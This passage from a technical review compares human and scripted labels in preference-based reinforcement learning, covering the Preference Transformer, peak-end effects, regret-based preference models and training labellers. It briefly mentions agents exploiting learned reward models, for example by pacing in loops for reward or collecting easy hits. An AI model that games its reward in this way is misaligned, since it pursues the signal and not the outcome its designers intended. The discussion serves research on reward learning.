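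A later study casts doubt on these differences, because repeating an experiment can evidently change the result more than replacing people with a script does. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, trained the same kinds of reward model on the same crowd labels. TD3BC with the transformer averaged 52 instead of the earlier 72, which removes the crowd's advantage in that row. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, IQL with the transformer scored 89 instead of 23.

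Agents trained on these datasets can also score surprisingly well with very few labels. Pang and colleagues propose a diffusion-based reward model that, with IQL and crowd labels, averaged 79 from 2,000 labelled pairs, 77 from 50 and 65 from two. Offline algorithms keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, much of which is already competent. If two comparisons are enough for a score of 65, similar scores from human and scripted labels are weak evidence that the labels themselves are similar.

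The crowd's labels were also unusually clean. Yuan and colleagues labelled and explained five examples for the workers, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on pairs labelled by experts. In a trial on a driving task, these steps raised the workers' agreement with the experts to 98%. The results therefore apply to people carefully taught what to look for.

Yuan and colleagues report higher scores with crowd labels than with scripted ones in all five Atari games they tested, though in three of them the difference was well within the variation between runs. The clearest difference was in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, the reverse of what Ibarz and colleagues found. Both results could be explained by how people compare clips that contain no scoring. The script has no basis for a preference between such clips, but a person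 can favour the one in which the paddle hits the ball. That preference may help an agent that is still learning to keep the ball in play, but mislead one that already can into collecting easy hits.

### Does the choice of labeller change which method looks best?

Researchers mostly use oracles to compare methods, so a change in the ranking under human labels would matter more than a general drop in scores. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested three methods with both oracle and human labels in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their own method, DPPO, skips the reward model and trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. The other two combine the Preference Transformer reward model with IQL or CQL.

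With human labels, the averages on six robot datasets were 79 for DPPO, 68 for the IQL version and 62 for the CQL version. With scripted labels, the first two did about as well as before, but the CQL version did much worse. DPPO remained the best, so the paper's main conclusion held, but DPPO's lead over the CQL version was much larger. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. Yuan and colleagues' results for CQL with a transformer were also worse with scripted labels, but the drop was only from 56 to 52.

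Other rankings of methods have stayed the same when human labels replaced scripted ones. Pang and colleagues report that their diffusion model outperformed earlier reward models with both crowd and scripted labels. The rating method of Kharyal and colleagues also still outperformed the methods it was compared with when real people gave the ratings.

The choice of labeller can determine whether an experiment works. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten labelled pairs and uses the similarity of video clips to guess labels for thousands more. The ten labels normally come from a scripted teacher, but on one Hopper dataset scripted labels were ineffective with the existing methods even in large numbers, so the researchers used human labels. Yuan and colleagues had scored 70 with scripted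 labels and IQL on a Hopper dataset of the same type, so the failure may depend on the details of the set-up. Because of the substitution, the paper's average for the walking and hopping tasks combines results from scripted and human labels.

Such comparisons remain uncommon, since fewer than half of the 45 studies in Muslimani and Taylor's survey tested on anyone but their own authors. Muslimani and Taylor's own 16-person test is small compared with the crowd studies, but it avoids the problem of researchers labelling clips when they know how the method works.

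### Grading people by the oracle's standard

In nearly all these comparisons, the researchers score both agents by the task reward. This favours the oracle, which uses the same reward to label the clips. Suppose people and the task reward disagree about what good walking looks like, and researchers grade two agents by both standards. The results might look like this, with 1 as the best possible score under each standard:

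| Agent trained on | Graded by the task reward | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Human labels | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Each agent is better by its own labeller's standard. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that human labels are worse, even though the reward model accurately learned what people wanted. The robot and Atari comparisons above include only that column.

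An equal or higher score with human labels is therefore more informative than a lower one. On the Ant and in Enduro, agents trained on human labels scored higher on a standard their labellers had not been using. A lower score could mean that people made mistakes, that the reward model failed to learn from their labels, that the agent exploited the reward model, or that people wanted something else. Ibarz and colleagues could narrow down the cause because they examined the reward model and measured the effect of mistakes separately. More than one cause can apply at once. The labeller in Pong valued hits over points but presumably did not want the agent to miss the ball, so that agent failed by both the labeller's standard and the oracle's.

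The task reward can also miss obvious differences in behaviour. Lee and colleagues' one-legged Walker already had the maximum score, so their two-legged version could not score higher. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, an agent trained on human labels to walk was running, since a video frame shows both feet off the ground. The labellers had the 2017 instructions for the Walker, which based the ranking on rightward movement and height and did not mention walking. They may have got the behaviour the instructions described, and the agents' average return of 0.80 does not show whether an agent walked or ran.

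An and colleagues describe a Hopper that stood still after training on 200 human comparisons. Their description of the desired behaviour includes keeping its balance and not falling, and a motionless robot does both. It failed by the task reward, which requires moving forward. The score alone cannot show whether the reward model failed to learn the labellers' preferences or learned them accurately.

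A fairer comparison uses a measure that neither labeller defines, such as how often a car reaches its goal. Across three driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues report average success rates of 71% after training on crowd labels, 63% on scripted labels and 70% on the task reward. That reward combined eight terms and had taken several rounds of adjustment. In the left-turn task, the rates were 70%, 52% and 53%, in the same order. On a straight road, the crowd-trained car drove more slowly than the one trained on the task reward and succeeded less often (62% compared with 71%). These are rough estimates from three runs per condition, but they show that training on the task reward does not always best achieve the outcome its designers wanted.

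Researchers could also fill in the second column by showing people videos of both agents and asking which is better. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach the Hopper to do backflips. No task reward existed for backflips, so they judged the agent by watching it and had no oracle-trained agent to compare it with.

### What the labellers were told to ignore

Labellers' instructions brought their judgements closer to a state-based oracle's. Contractors in the 2017 Atari experiments were told not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, and to disregard whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level.

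For some robots, the instructions specified how to combine good and bad moments. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep its tip near a target. Contractors had to rate an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout above one that was near for a while and far for a while. An oracle can apply that rule by giving each step a penalty that grows faster than the distance and adding up the penalties.

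Ibarz and colleagues also told their contractors to judge only the visible outcome. Under that instruction, a contractor should not have withheld credit for treasure because the agent hadn't fetched the key before the clip began. Metcalf and colleagues adapted the 2017 wording for all three of their tasks. The clips in the 2017 and 2018 experiments were also short, which left little time for an early event to change the meaning of a later one.

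## Do people's judgements of behaviour depend on its history?

Labellers who see short clips and are told to judge only the visible outcome have little opportunity to consider earlier events. Psychologists have studied how people judge a whole experience afterwards, without these limits.

### Peaks, ends and duration

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Most still felt pain at 15°C, but distinctly less, according to *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*. When the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, about seven in ten chose the longer one, although it added more pain to that of the shorter one.

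Another experiment from that year used short films without a plot, some pleasant and some unpleasant. Viewers moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment, then rated each film as a whole. According to *From Experience to Memory*, the most extreme moment and the final moments predicted the overall rating best. The slider does not seem to have caused this, because *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports similar overall ratings from sessions without it.

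These results led to the peak-end rule, which predicts the remembered rating of an experience as a weighted average of its peak and its end. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) links the rule to *duration neglect*, the finding that the length of an experience often makes little difference to how people later rate it.

Later research has qualified both findings. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that, in a mentally demanding task, the average, peak and final discomfort each helped to predict what people remembered, but the total did not. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the influence of the peak and the end weakens after somewhere between three and seven weeks. It also reports that when people rate a whole day, the average weighted by duration predicts their rating best, and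 they largely ignore how the day ended. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* notes that duration can also matter when something draws attention to it.

Not all of this carries over to reward modelling. Labellers answer within seconds, so fading over weeks is irrelevant. Because the two clips in a pair normally have the same length, duration neglect cannot change a preference, and ranking clips by their average gives the same order as ranking them by their total. A bigger difference is that the volunteers rated their own pain or pleasure, whereas a labeller judges how well a robot performs a task. Watching a simulated robot walk is also a very mild experience, and the evidence for the rule is weaker for mild experiences.

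### What the rule would do to a label

Suppose a labeller does apply the rule, with equal weight on the peak and the end, to two clips of five steps each.

| Clip | Reward per step | Sum | Peak | End | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uneven | 0, 0, 5, 0, 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

An oracle prefers the steady clip to the uneven one, by 10 to 9. The labeller prefers the uneven clip, by 4.5 to 2. B-Pref's Myopic teacher also gives more weight to late moments, but it would still prefer the steady clip, though only by 8.19 to 8.05.

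The changes in this labeller's running score give a reward that depends on history, as they do for someone who judges by the best moment. For the uneven clip, the changes are 0, 0, 5, −2.5 and 2, so a moment worth 0 leaves the score unchanged before the peak but lowers it by 2.5 just after. A model needs to store only the highest value so far and the latest one. Mitsokapas and Harris model people who choose between two options by the best experience each has given them, and likewise add the remembered peaks to the state.

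Under the peak-end rule, the labeller still gives each moment a fixed value and only combines those values in an unusual way. A labeller who counts the treasure only if the agent already has the key gives the same moment a different value depending on what happened before. Evidence for the peak-end rule therefore supports unequal weighting, but provides little evidence about rewards that depend on earlier events.

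Other findings suggest that order matters. *Subjective functions* (2025) summarises studies in which people preferred payments that rose over time, even when the total was lower, and preferred discomfort that decreased. The peak-end rule cannot fully express this preference for improvement. It gives the same score to a clip with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and one with values 3, 2, 1, 4, because both have a peak and an end of 4. A person who prefers improvement would choose the first.

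These ideas are hard to apply to clips. *PREFAB* (2026), which studies people's ratings of their own emotions, points out that peaks and ends are hard to define in a continuous episode with overlapping events. In reward modelling, the software cuts clips at arbitrary points, so the last frame is seldom the end of an event. A labeller who prefers clips that end well may also be thinking ahead, since a robot in a good position is likely to do well next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the values of a clip's first and last states affect preferences independently of its partial return.

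### A reward model with history and weights

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a reward model that allows for both departures from the standard assumptions. It replaces the sum in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^0_t\, \hat r^0_t + \exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}.$$

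The reward *r̂*ₜ can depend on every state and action in the clip up to step *t*. The weight *w*ₜ can depend on the whole clip, so a later event can change how much an earlier step counts. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, and all weights are 1, the formula reduces to the standard one.

The clip first passes through a causal transformer, a network in which the output for each step can draw on earlier steps but not on later ones. It produces 256 numbers per step that summarise the clip so far. A second layer, the preference attention layer, computes three things from each summary: a query **q**ₜ, a key **k**ₜ and the reward *r̂*ₜ. The query and the key are lists of numbers, and the better the query of step *i* matches the key of step *t*, the larger the share that step *t* gets from step *i*. The softmax function makes the shares from each step add up to 1. The weight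 of step *t* is its average share:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \operatorname{softmax}\big(\{\langle \mathbf q_i, \mathbf k_{t'}\rangle\}_{t'=1}^{H}\big)_t.$$

In a two-step clip, the first step's shares might be 0.8 and 0.2 and the second's 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the weights 0.6 and 0.4. The weights always add up to 1, so the model scores a clip by a weighted average of its rewards.

To train an agent, the software gives the model the last 100 steps and passes on only the latest reward *r̂*ₜ, discarding the weights. This makes sense if the weights capture quirks of human attention that an agent should not copy, but the labels provide little information for separating the reward from the weight. A moment with a weight of 0.1 and a reward of 5 adds as much to a clip's score as one with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 1, yet the agent would receive five times as much reward for the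 first.

Kim and colleagues labelled the pairs of clips themselves, arguing that control tasks need expert judges. Each clip lasted three seconds (100 steps), and they could mark a pair as a tie. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset, which took ten minutes or less for most datasets and one to two hours for the slowest.

### What the transformer achieved

The experiments used three groups of tasks, with four datasets of recorded behaviour in each. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The second group is Hopper and Walker. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can into a bin. The researchers trained three reward models on the same labels: a state-based network, an LSTM based on that of Early and colleagues, and the transformer. They then trained agents with the offline algorithm IQL.

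The table shows average scores over eight runs per dataset, first for human labels and then for an error-free scripted teacher. Robosuite scores are success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Task reward | State-based network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.79 | 20.16 / 26.31 | 24.29 / 38.97 | 49.35 / 50.00 |
| Hopper and Walker | 84.37 | 62.43 / 79.60 | 70.98 / 85.56 | 83.72 / 80.10 |
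| Robosuite | 78.56 | 72.81 / 77.31 | 68.69 / 73.37 | 74.66 / 77.63 |

With human labels, the transformer has the highest average score of the three reward models in every group, and on AntMaze it scores more than twice as high as either of the others. The researchers also watched and compared AntMaze agents without knowing which reward model had trained each one, and preferred those trained with the transformer.

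In two AntMaze clips, the learned reward rose as the ant approached the goal and fell when it flipped over. The learned weights spiked at the turn towards the goal and at the flip, which a viewer would plausibly notice.

### Is history the reason?

The LSTM also takes the past into account, but on AntMaze it scored only four points more than the state-based network. It did better on one of the four datasets and no better or worse on the other three, including the hardest, where it scored zero. On Robosuite it scored lower on average. If access to history were enough, the LSTM should have gained more. It may be harder to train on a few hundred comparisons, since Early and colleagues had trained it on thousands of return labels.

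The scripted labels provide a better test because the scripted teacher adds up the task reward with equal weights, so its labels contain neither history-dependence nor unequal weighting. On AntMaze, the transformer still beat the state-based network by 24 points, compared with 29 with human labels, so most of its advantage there cannot come from anything peculiar to human judgement. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses past steps to produce a reward that is easier to learn from. A model can do this even if the labeller ignores history.

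On Hopper and Walker, the transformer led the state-based network by 21 points with human labels and by less than one point with scripted labels. This looks like better evidence that people's judgements depend on history, but most of the 21 points come from one Hopper dataset. The state-based network averaged 12 on that dataset with a standard deviation of 30, which suggests that its training was unstable.

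Another clue is how well agents perform when their policies see only the current state. In the experiments of Early and colleagues, agents without the hidden state did poorly even when every reward was correct. The transformer's agents saw only the current state, yet on AntMaze they came within ten points of agents trained on the task reward. When Kim and colleagues gave the agents some history, by adding the previous predicted reward, the average score fell from 49 to 38 on AntMaze and from 84 to 77 on the Hopper and Walker. They attribute the drop to settings that earlier researchers had tuned for agents without memory. A single number also carries little information about the past. Still, the agents that saw only the current state did well without whatever history the reward model used.

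The transformer differs from the state-based network in its architecture, its use of history and its unequal weighting of moments. The paper's comparisons do not separate the effects of these differences. Testing a transformer with unequal weights but state-based rewards, and another with history but equal weights, would show which change matters.

### What the scripted teacher missed

Kim and colleagues also compared their labels with the scripted teacher's and found considerable disagreement in all tasks. They conclude that the script does not capture the context of the behaviour. In one AntMaze pair, the script did not account for which way the ant was heading. In another, its label favoured an ant that was closer to the goal but had flipped over.

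People noticed things that the script ignored, but detecting them does not require memory. AntMaze's state contains the ant's position in the maze, the orientation of its body and its velocity, so a state-based reward can penalise an upside-down ant from a single frame. It can also reward the ant's speed along the route to the goal. The sum of that reward over a clip is the distance gained, so an ant that wanders in a circle gets a total of about zero. Labellers were told to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, and both conditions can be detected from the current state.

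AntMaze's task reward may explain much of the disagreement. According to the paper's task description, the ant earns a reward only when it is within a fixed distance of the goal. Most three-second clips from elsewhere in the maze would then total zero, giving the script no basis for a preference, while a person could easily tell progress from a fall. In the paper's discussion of the flipped ant, however, the script chooses the ant nearer the goal, which suggests a reward that increases with proximity. Under either reward, the disagreement shows that people were not using the benchmark's reward function, but not that they were using a history-dependent one.

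The labellers would demonstrate history-dependence only if they treated the same state differently because of what had happened before. For example, they might accept an ant entering a dead end for the first time but penalise it for going back in.

Kim and colleagues' best case for memory is a Hopper that does two backflips in each jump. They taught it with 300 comparisons in three rounds, while an agent trained with a state-based reward model failed to learn the double backflip. A Hopper that is upside down in mid-air should keep spinning if this is its first flip and prepare to land if it is its second. But the state may contain some information about the number of flips. If the simulator lets the torso's angle grow beyond a full turn, the angle shows how many turns the robot has made. A reward for spinning fast at a great height might also produce two flips without counting them. The paper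 gives no success rates for either model, so the demonstration is suggestive, but it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

### State-based models with better tuning

A weak baseline can make a new method look necessary. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) reused Kim and colleagues' human labels for the Hopper, Walker and Robosuite tasks. They carefully tuned a state-based reward model and also trained it on random sub-sections of the clips. Its average score, calculated from their results, is 88 on the Hopper and Walker tasks, compared with 62 for the original state-based network and 84 for the transformer. On Robosuite, it averages 80, compared with 73 and 75 respectively. The tuned model beat the transformer's reported score on five of the eight datasets, including all four in Robosuite.

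Their own method has no separate reward model. It relies on the agent's *Q-function*, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. Subtracting the expected value of the next state leaves the reward for the current step:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The method adjusts *Q* until these implied rewards fit the preferences. The rewards are again state-based. The method also beat the transformer's reported score on five of the eight datasets, with less than a tenth as many parameters.

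Hejna and Sadigh tuned their own models but took the transformer's scores from the earlier paper, which favours their models. Their main comparison also leaves out AntMaze, where the transformer had its largest lead. With those caveats, the result removes most of the evidence that human labels for these robots require a reward model with memory. Results on the crowd labels of Yuan and colleagues support the same conclusion, since with IQL the state-based model averaged slightly higher than the transformer.

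The weights have a similar problem. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) keeps a state-based reward model but guides how it divides a clip's return among the steps. Verma and Metcalf train a transformer to predict what the robot will do next and treat the steps the transformer relies on most as the most important. If the predicted return is 10 and four steps have importance 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the method nudges their rewards towards 1, 1, 6 and 2. The preferences still have to be right, because the method learns nothing when this nudge outweighs them.

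The average normalised success rate on a set of robot-arm tasks rose from 0.56 with PEBBLE to 0.66, and the normalised return on walking tasks rose from 0.48 to 0.59. Dividing the return equally among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, so the importance estimates mattered. Verma and Metcalf justify these estimates on the grounds that human viewers attend selectively, but all their labels came from synthetic teachers that gave every step equal weight. Unequal weights can evidently help a reward model assign credit to steps even when the labeller weights them equally. The spikes in Kim and colleagues' plots are therefore weak evidence of how people combine moments.

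State-based models have also learned from people who did not design the experiment. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses a decision tree as the reward model. The tree divides states and actions into boxes and gives each box one reward. With rewards learned from 62 people's comparisons, agents came close to the oracle's results on landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum. No tree fitted to human labels used the agent's action, so the rewards depended only on the state.

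The same method failed with human labels on a maze and a driving task. The driving tree rewarded the car for staying in a narrow corridor, because most successful cars in the recordings had driven straight ahead. The driving failure is therefore not clear evidence that people judge history. Bewley and Lecue blame the accidental correlation between driving straight and succeeding, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because an oracle's labels on the same recordings produced a good driver. The human labels must have differed in some way that made the correlation more harmful.

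### When people step in

Corrections reveal when a person loses patience as well as what they want. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could interrupt it at any time. The study turned the behaviour before each interruption into preferences between moments, following two hypotheses. Under *steady decline*, each moment is worse than the one before. Under *peak-and-drop*, inspired by the peak-end rule, the behaviour improves up to some moment and then deteriorates.

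A network learned a value for each moment from these preferences. A second network used the values from the last ten seconds to predict how soon the person would step in. With the best of three training settings, its average error was 0.94 seconds under steady decline and 1.11 seconds under peak-and-drop. So the peak-end idea described the run-up to a correction less well than the simpler hypothesis of steady decline.

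Wang and Fitzgerald also shuffled the values in time before making the prediction, which increased the error for five of the six models tested. The order of events therefore helps to predict when people intervene. But order would also help to predict the interventions of an observer who has no memory and stops the arm as soon as its current state is bad enough. A fall from 5 to 4 to 3 is a sign that this point is near, and shuffling the values removes the trend. To show that the past affects the judgement itself, a study would have to bring the arm to the same state by two different routes and find that people intervene more often after one than after the other.

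### Standards that drift between queries

A labeller's history also includes the clips they saw in earlier queries. After watching an agent improve for an hour, they may call a walk mediocre even though they would have called it excellent at the start.

The rating method of Kharyal and colleagues allows for such changes. Early in training, when most behaviour is bad, raters can use several grades of bad. As better behaviour appears, the method merges these grades into one and adds new classes. It can do this because it uses only the order of the ratings and needs no fixed boundaries between classes. Kharyal and colleagues justify the design by citing *response shift* and *recalibration*, terms for changes in people's internal standards over time. Both terms come from research on how patients rate their own health, which makes drift among labellers plausible but does not show how large it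 is.

Pairwise preferences are unaffected by the simplest kind of drift, in which a labeller becomes stricter by the same amount for every clip. If every clip loses 2 points, the preference between any two stays the same, but a clip that drops from 6 to 4 may be rated "neutral" instead of "good". Preferences can change, however, when the labeller's priorities change. A labeller might first care only about whether the robot stays upright and later, once it always does, about how smoothly it moves. A reward model trained on all the answers together would then learn a mixture of the two priorities.

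Without repeated clips, drift is hard to detect in ordinary training data, because later queries also show a better agent.

### How the clips are shown

Showing two clips one after the other can add an order effect, because the first may anchor the labeller's judgement of the second. Bewley and Lecue therefore showed the clips side by side. They also looped them and set no time limit, so that participants could review every part many times. They hoped this would partly counteract the peak-end effect but did not test whether it did.

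Looping the clips should affect the two kinds of order effect differently. By the third viewing, a labeller knows the beginning of a clip as well as its end, so a bias towards the end that comes from poor memory should shrink. A preference for fetching the key before the treasure should remain, and may even strengthen, because the labeller is less likely to have missed the key. Researchers could test this by showing the same pairs once to some people and on a loop to others. An order effect that disappeared with looping would be a flaw in the labels that an agent should not learn, while one that remained would more likely reflect what people want.

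## What if people do not judge by accumulated reward?

A person who prefers a clip because it ends well may be considering what would happen next. Suppose two robots earn no reward during a short clip, but one finishes beside its goal and the other far from it. An oracle that adds up the rewards within each clip, called the partial return, gives both clips the same score, while most people would pick the first robot. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge clips by regret instead of partial return.

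### Calculating regret

Let *V*(*s*) be the most an agent could earn, on average, from state *s* onwards. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment σ with *H* steps is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t + V(s_H)\Big).$$

The first term is what the agent could have earned from the start of the segment. The bracket is what it earned during the segment plus what it could still earn afterwards. The difference is the return that the agent permanently lost, which is zero if every action was the best available.

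Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal that is five steps away.

| Clip | Partial return | *V* at the start | *V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The regret model replaces the partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret. It predicts that a labeller prefers the first clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98, whereas the partial-return model predicts 0.5.

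The two models differ most clearly on tasks where the reward stays the same until the end, such as chess or a race to a goal. They agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because no reward is left to earn afterwards. The models therefore disagree mostly on short clips, which labellers usually see.

When outcomes are partly random, the formula above would blame or credit the agent for luck. The general version uses the average outcome of each action instead:

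$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A(s_t,a_t).$$

Here *Q* is the Q-function of the best policy, and *A* = *Q* − *V* is the *advantage* of the action. The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. Buying a lottery ticket normally has a negative advantage, even in a clip where the ticket wins, but an oracle that compares partial returns would prefer the winning clip to one where the agent keeps its money.

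### Fifty people and a delivery van

To test the two models on people, the researchers had to know the participants' reward function, so they taught them one. Participants drove a van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the episode. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants read instructions and practiced driving the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long.

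The researchers recruited 143 people online. They dropped 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. The two models predict different preferences for many of the pairs.

On preferences held out from fitting, the partial-return model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Neither model predicted individual answers well, since these losses correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of about 54% and 56%. Some of the loss was unavoidable because participants could call two clips equally good, and no model of this kind can get below 0.69 on such an answer.

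A third model had a separate weight for each part of the regret formula, and its loss was 0.55. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the start state −0.53. These weights would be 1 and −1 if people judged by regret, and both would be 0 if they judged by partial return. People therefore gave almost full credit for where the van ended up but corrected only about half for where it started, so a van that began near the destination still got some credit for its starting position.

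The researchers then used each model to learn rewards from the preferences and calculated the best policy for those rewards. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often.

The partial-return model reached this result only after the researchers collected more preferences. Trained on the first 1,437, it produced a policy that scored −12.7, where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, while the regret model scored 0.999. The partial-return model failed because preferences between clips of equal length don't show whether a constant should be added to the reward for every move, and that constant matters in a task that can end early. If every move earns $1 instead of costing $1, the van does best by never arriving. The researchers fixed this by adding preferences on pairs in which one clip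 ended early, with a reward of 0 from then on. The low score is therefore not evidence about how people judge, and an oracle's labels on clips of equal length caused a similar problem.

The better predictions are evidence about how people judge, but they come from a favourable setting in which participants knew the rewards in dollars and could see the whole map. A person judging a robot's backflip has no such values to go by and may not know what the best possible movement looks like.

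### Looking ahead does not require memory

A labeller who judges by regret does not need to remember earlier steps. Of the four departures from the standard model, regret falls under statistics other than the sum of rewards, but it is still a sum, with one equally weighted advantage term per step. Each term depends only on the current state and action, so an ordinary state-based network can fit these labels.

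A network trained on regret-based preferences learns the advantage, up to a constant, rather than the reward. In the race to the goal, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for bumping into a wall and −2 for a step away. The software passes the learned values to the agent as rewards.

This does not help with the key and the treasure. If the state omits the key, the best action at home depends on history, so its advantage does too.

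### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what happens when researchers assume partial return but people judge by regret. If the network learns the advantages exactly, the mistake does not harm the final policy. In every state, the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less, so an agent gets the maximum total of 0 only by always choosing a best action. This holds for any discount factor.

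Training can even become easier, because the reward for each step already includes its long-term consequences and the agent does not have to discover them. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with advantages learned from 100,000 synthetic preferences than with the true reward. This may partly explain why human labels did better than the game score in Enduro.

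The unknown constant causes the trouble. Suppose the network's numbers for the race are all 1.5 too high, which makes them 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Stepping towards the goal and back then earns 1 per round trip, so the agent does best by pacing back and forth for ever. If the numbers are only 0.5 too high, each round trip loses 1 and the agent heads for the goal.

Knox and colleagues found that such loops explained almost all the damage. In 1,080 runs, they compared an agent trained on the learned numbers as rewards with one that chose the action with the highest number in each state. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers had correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy ended the episode. Adding clips that continue after the end of an episode brought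 the constant closer to its correct value but left some error.

Choosing the action with the highest number avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every action does not change which is best. It also makes further training unnecessary. But this relies on people judging by regret. If they judge by partial return, the numbers are rewards, and an agent that picks the largest immediate reward may miss a larger one later.

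Advantages also apply only to the environment in which people judged them. If a new wall blocks the direct route to the goal, a reward of −1 per step still describes the task correctly. But the old advantages still give 0 for a step in the blocked direction, so the agent could push against the wall forever without penalty.

The same ambiguity affects chatbots. The methods used to train ChatGPT and Llama 2 on human preferences treated each answer as a complete task, without accounting for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes sense if raters judge whether an answer is the best next response, because the answer's advantage already includes those later effects.

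This helps explain why the standard method often works even when its assumption about people is wrong. It also means that an agent's good performance is weak evidence that its labellers were adding up rewards.

### Teaching people to follow the model

Researchers can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this, mostly with the delivery van. In each experiment, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and kept a third as a control. The table shows how often an error-free version of each rule matched people's answers, first for the control group and then for the group steered towards that rule.

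| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number beside each clip | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched people's answers better than partial return did. This repeats the earlier result with new participants, though the research teams overlap.

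The first method showed people each clip's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. This method cannot work in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward that the researchers are trying to learn. But it does show that people readily use a number displayed on the screen.

For the second method, participants learned to calculate either partial return or regret and practised on 12 pairs with feedback. They then answered a question that named the rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so their answers show how well they could calculate more than what they preferred. When they had to apply the rule to a spaceship with different rewards, training still worked for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect fatigue, because the people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation.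 The control group also matched regret fairly well without training, which left less room for improvement.

The third method changed only the wording of the question. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to random places, that wording lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count lucky outcomes, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret, which ignores luck.

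Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests compare hundreds of individual answers, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is with so few people. In the same-task training experiment, comprehension and attention checks excluded 9 of 19 people trained on partial return and 9 of 19 controls, but only 1 of 11 trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

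### Should labellers imitate the oracle?

There is a reasonable case for training labellers. A learning algorithm has to assume some link between what people want and how they answer, and training can make that assumption more accurate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their reward function, not the function itself. Labellers also always have some guidance. The contractors in 2017 had written instructions, and the wording of even a neutral question guides the answer to some extent.

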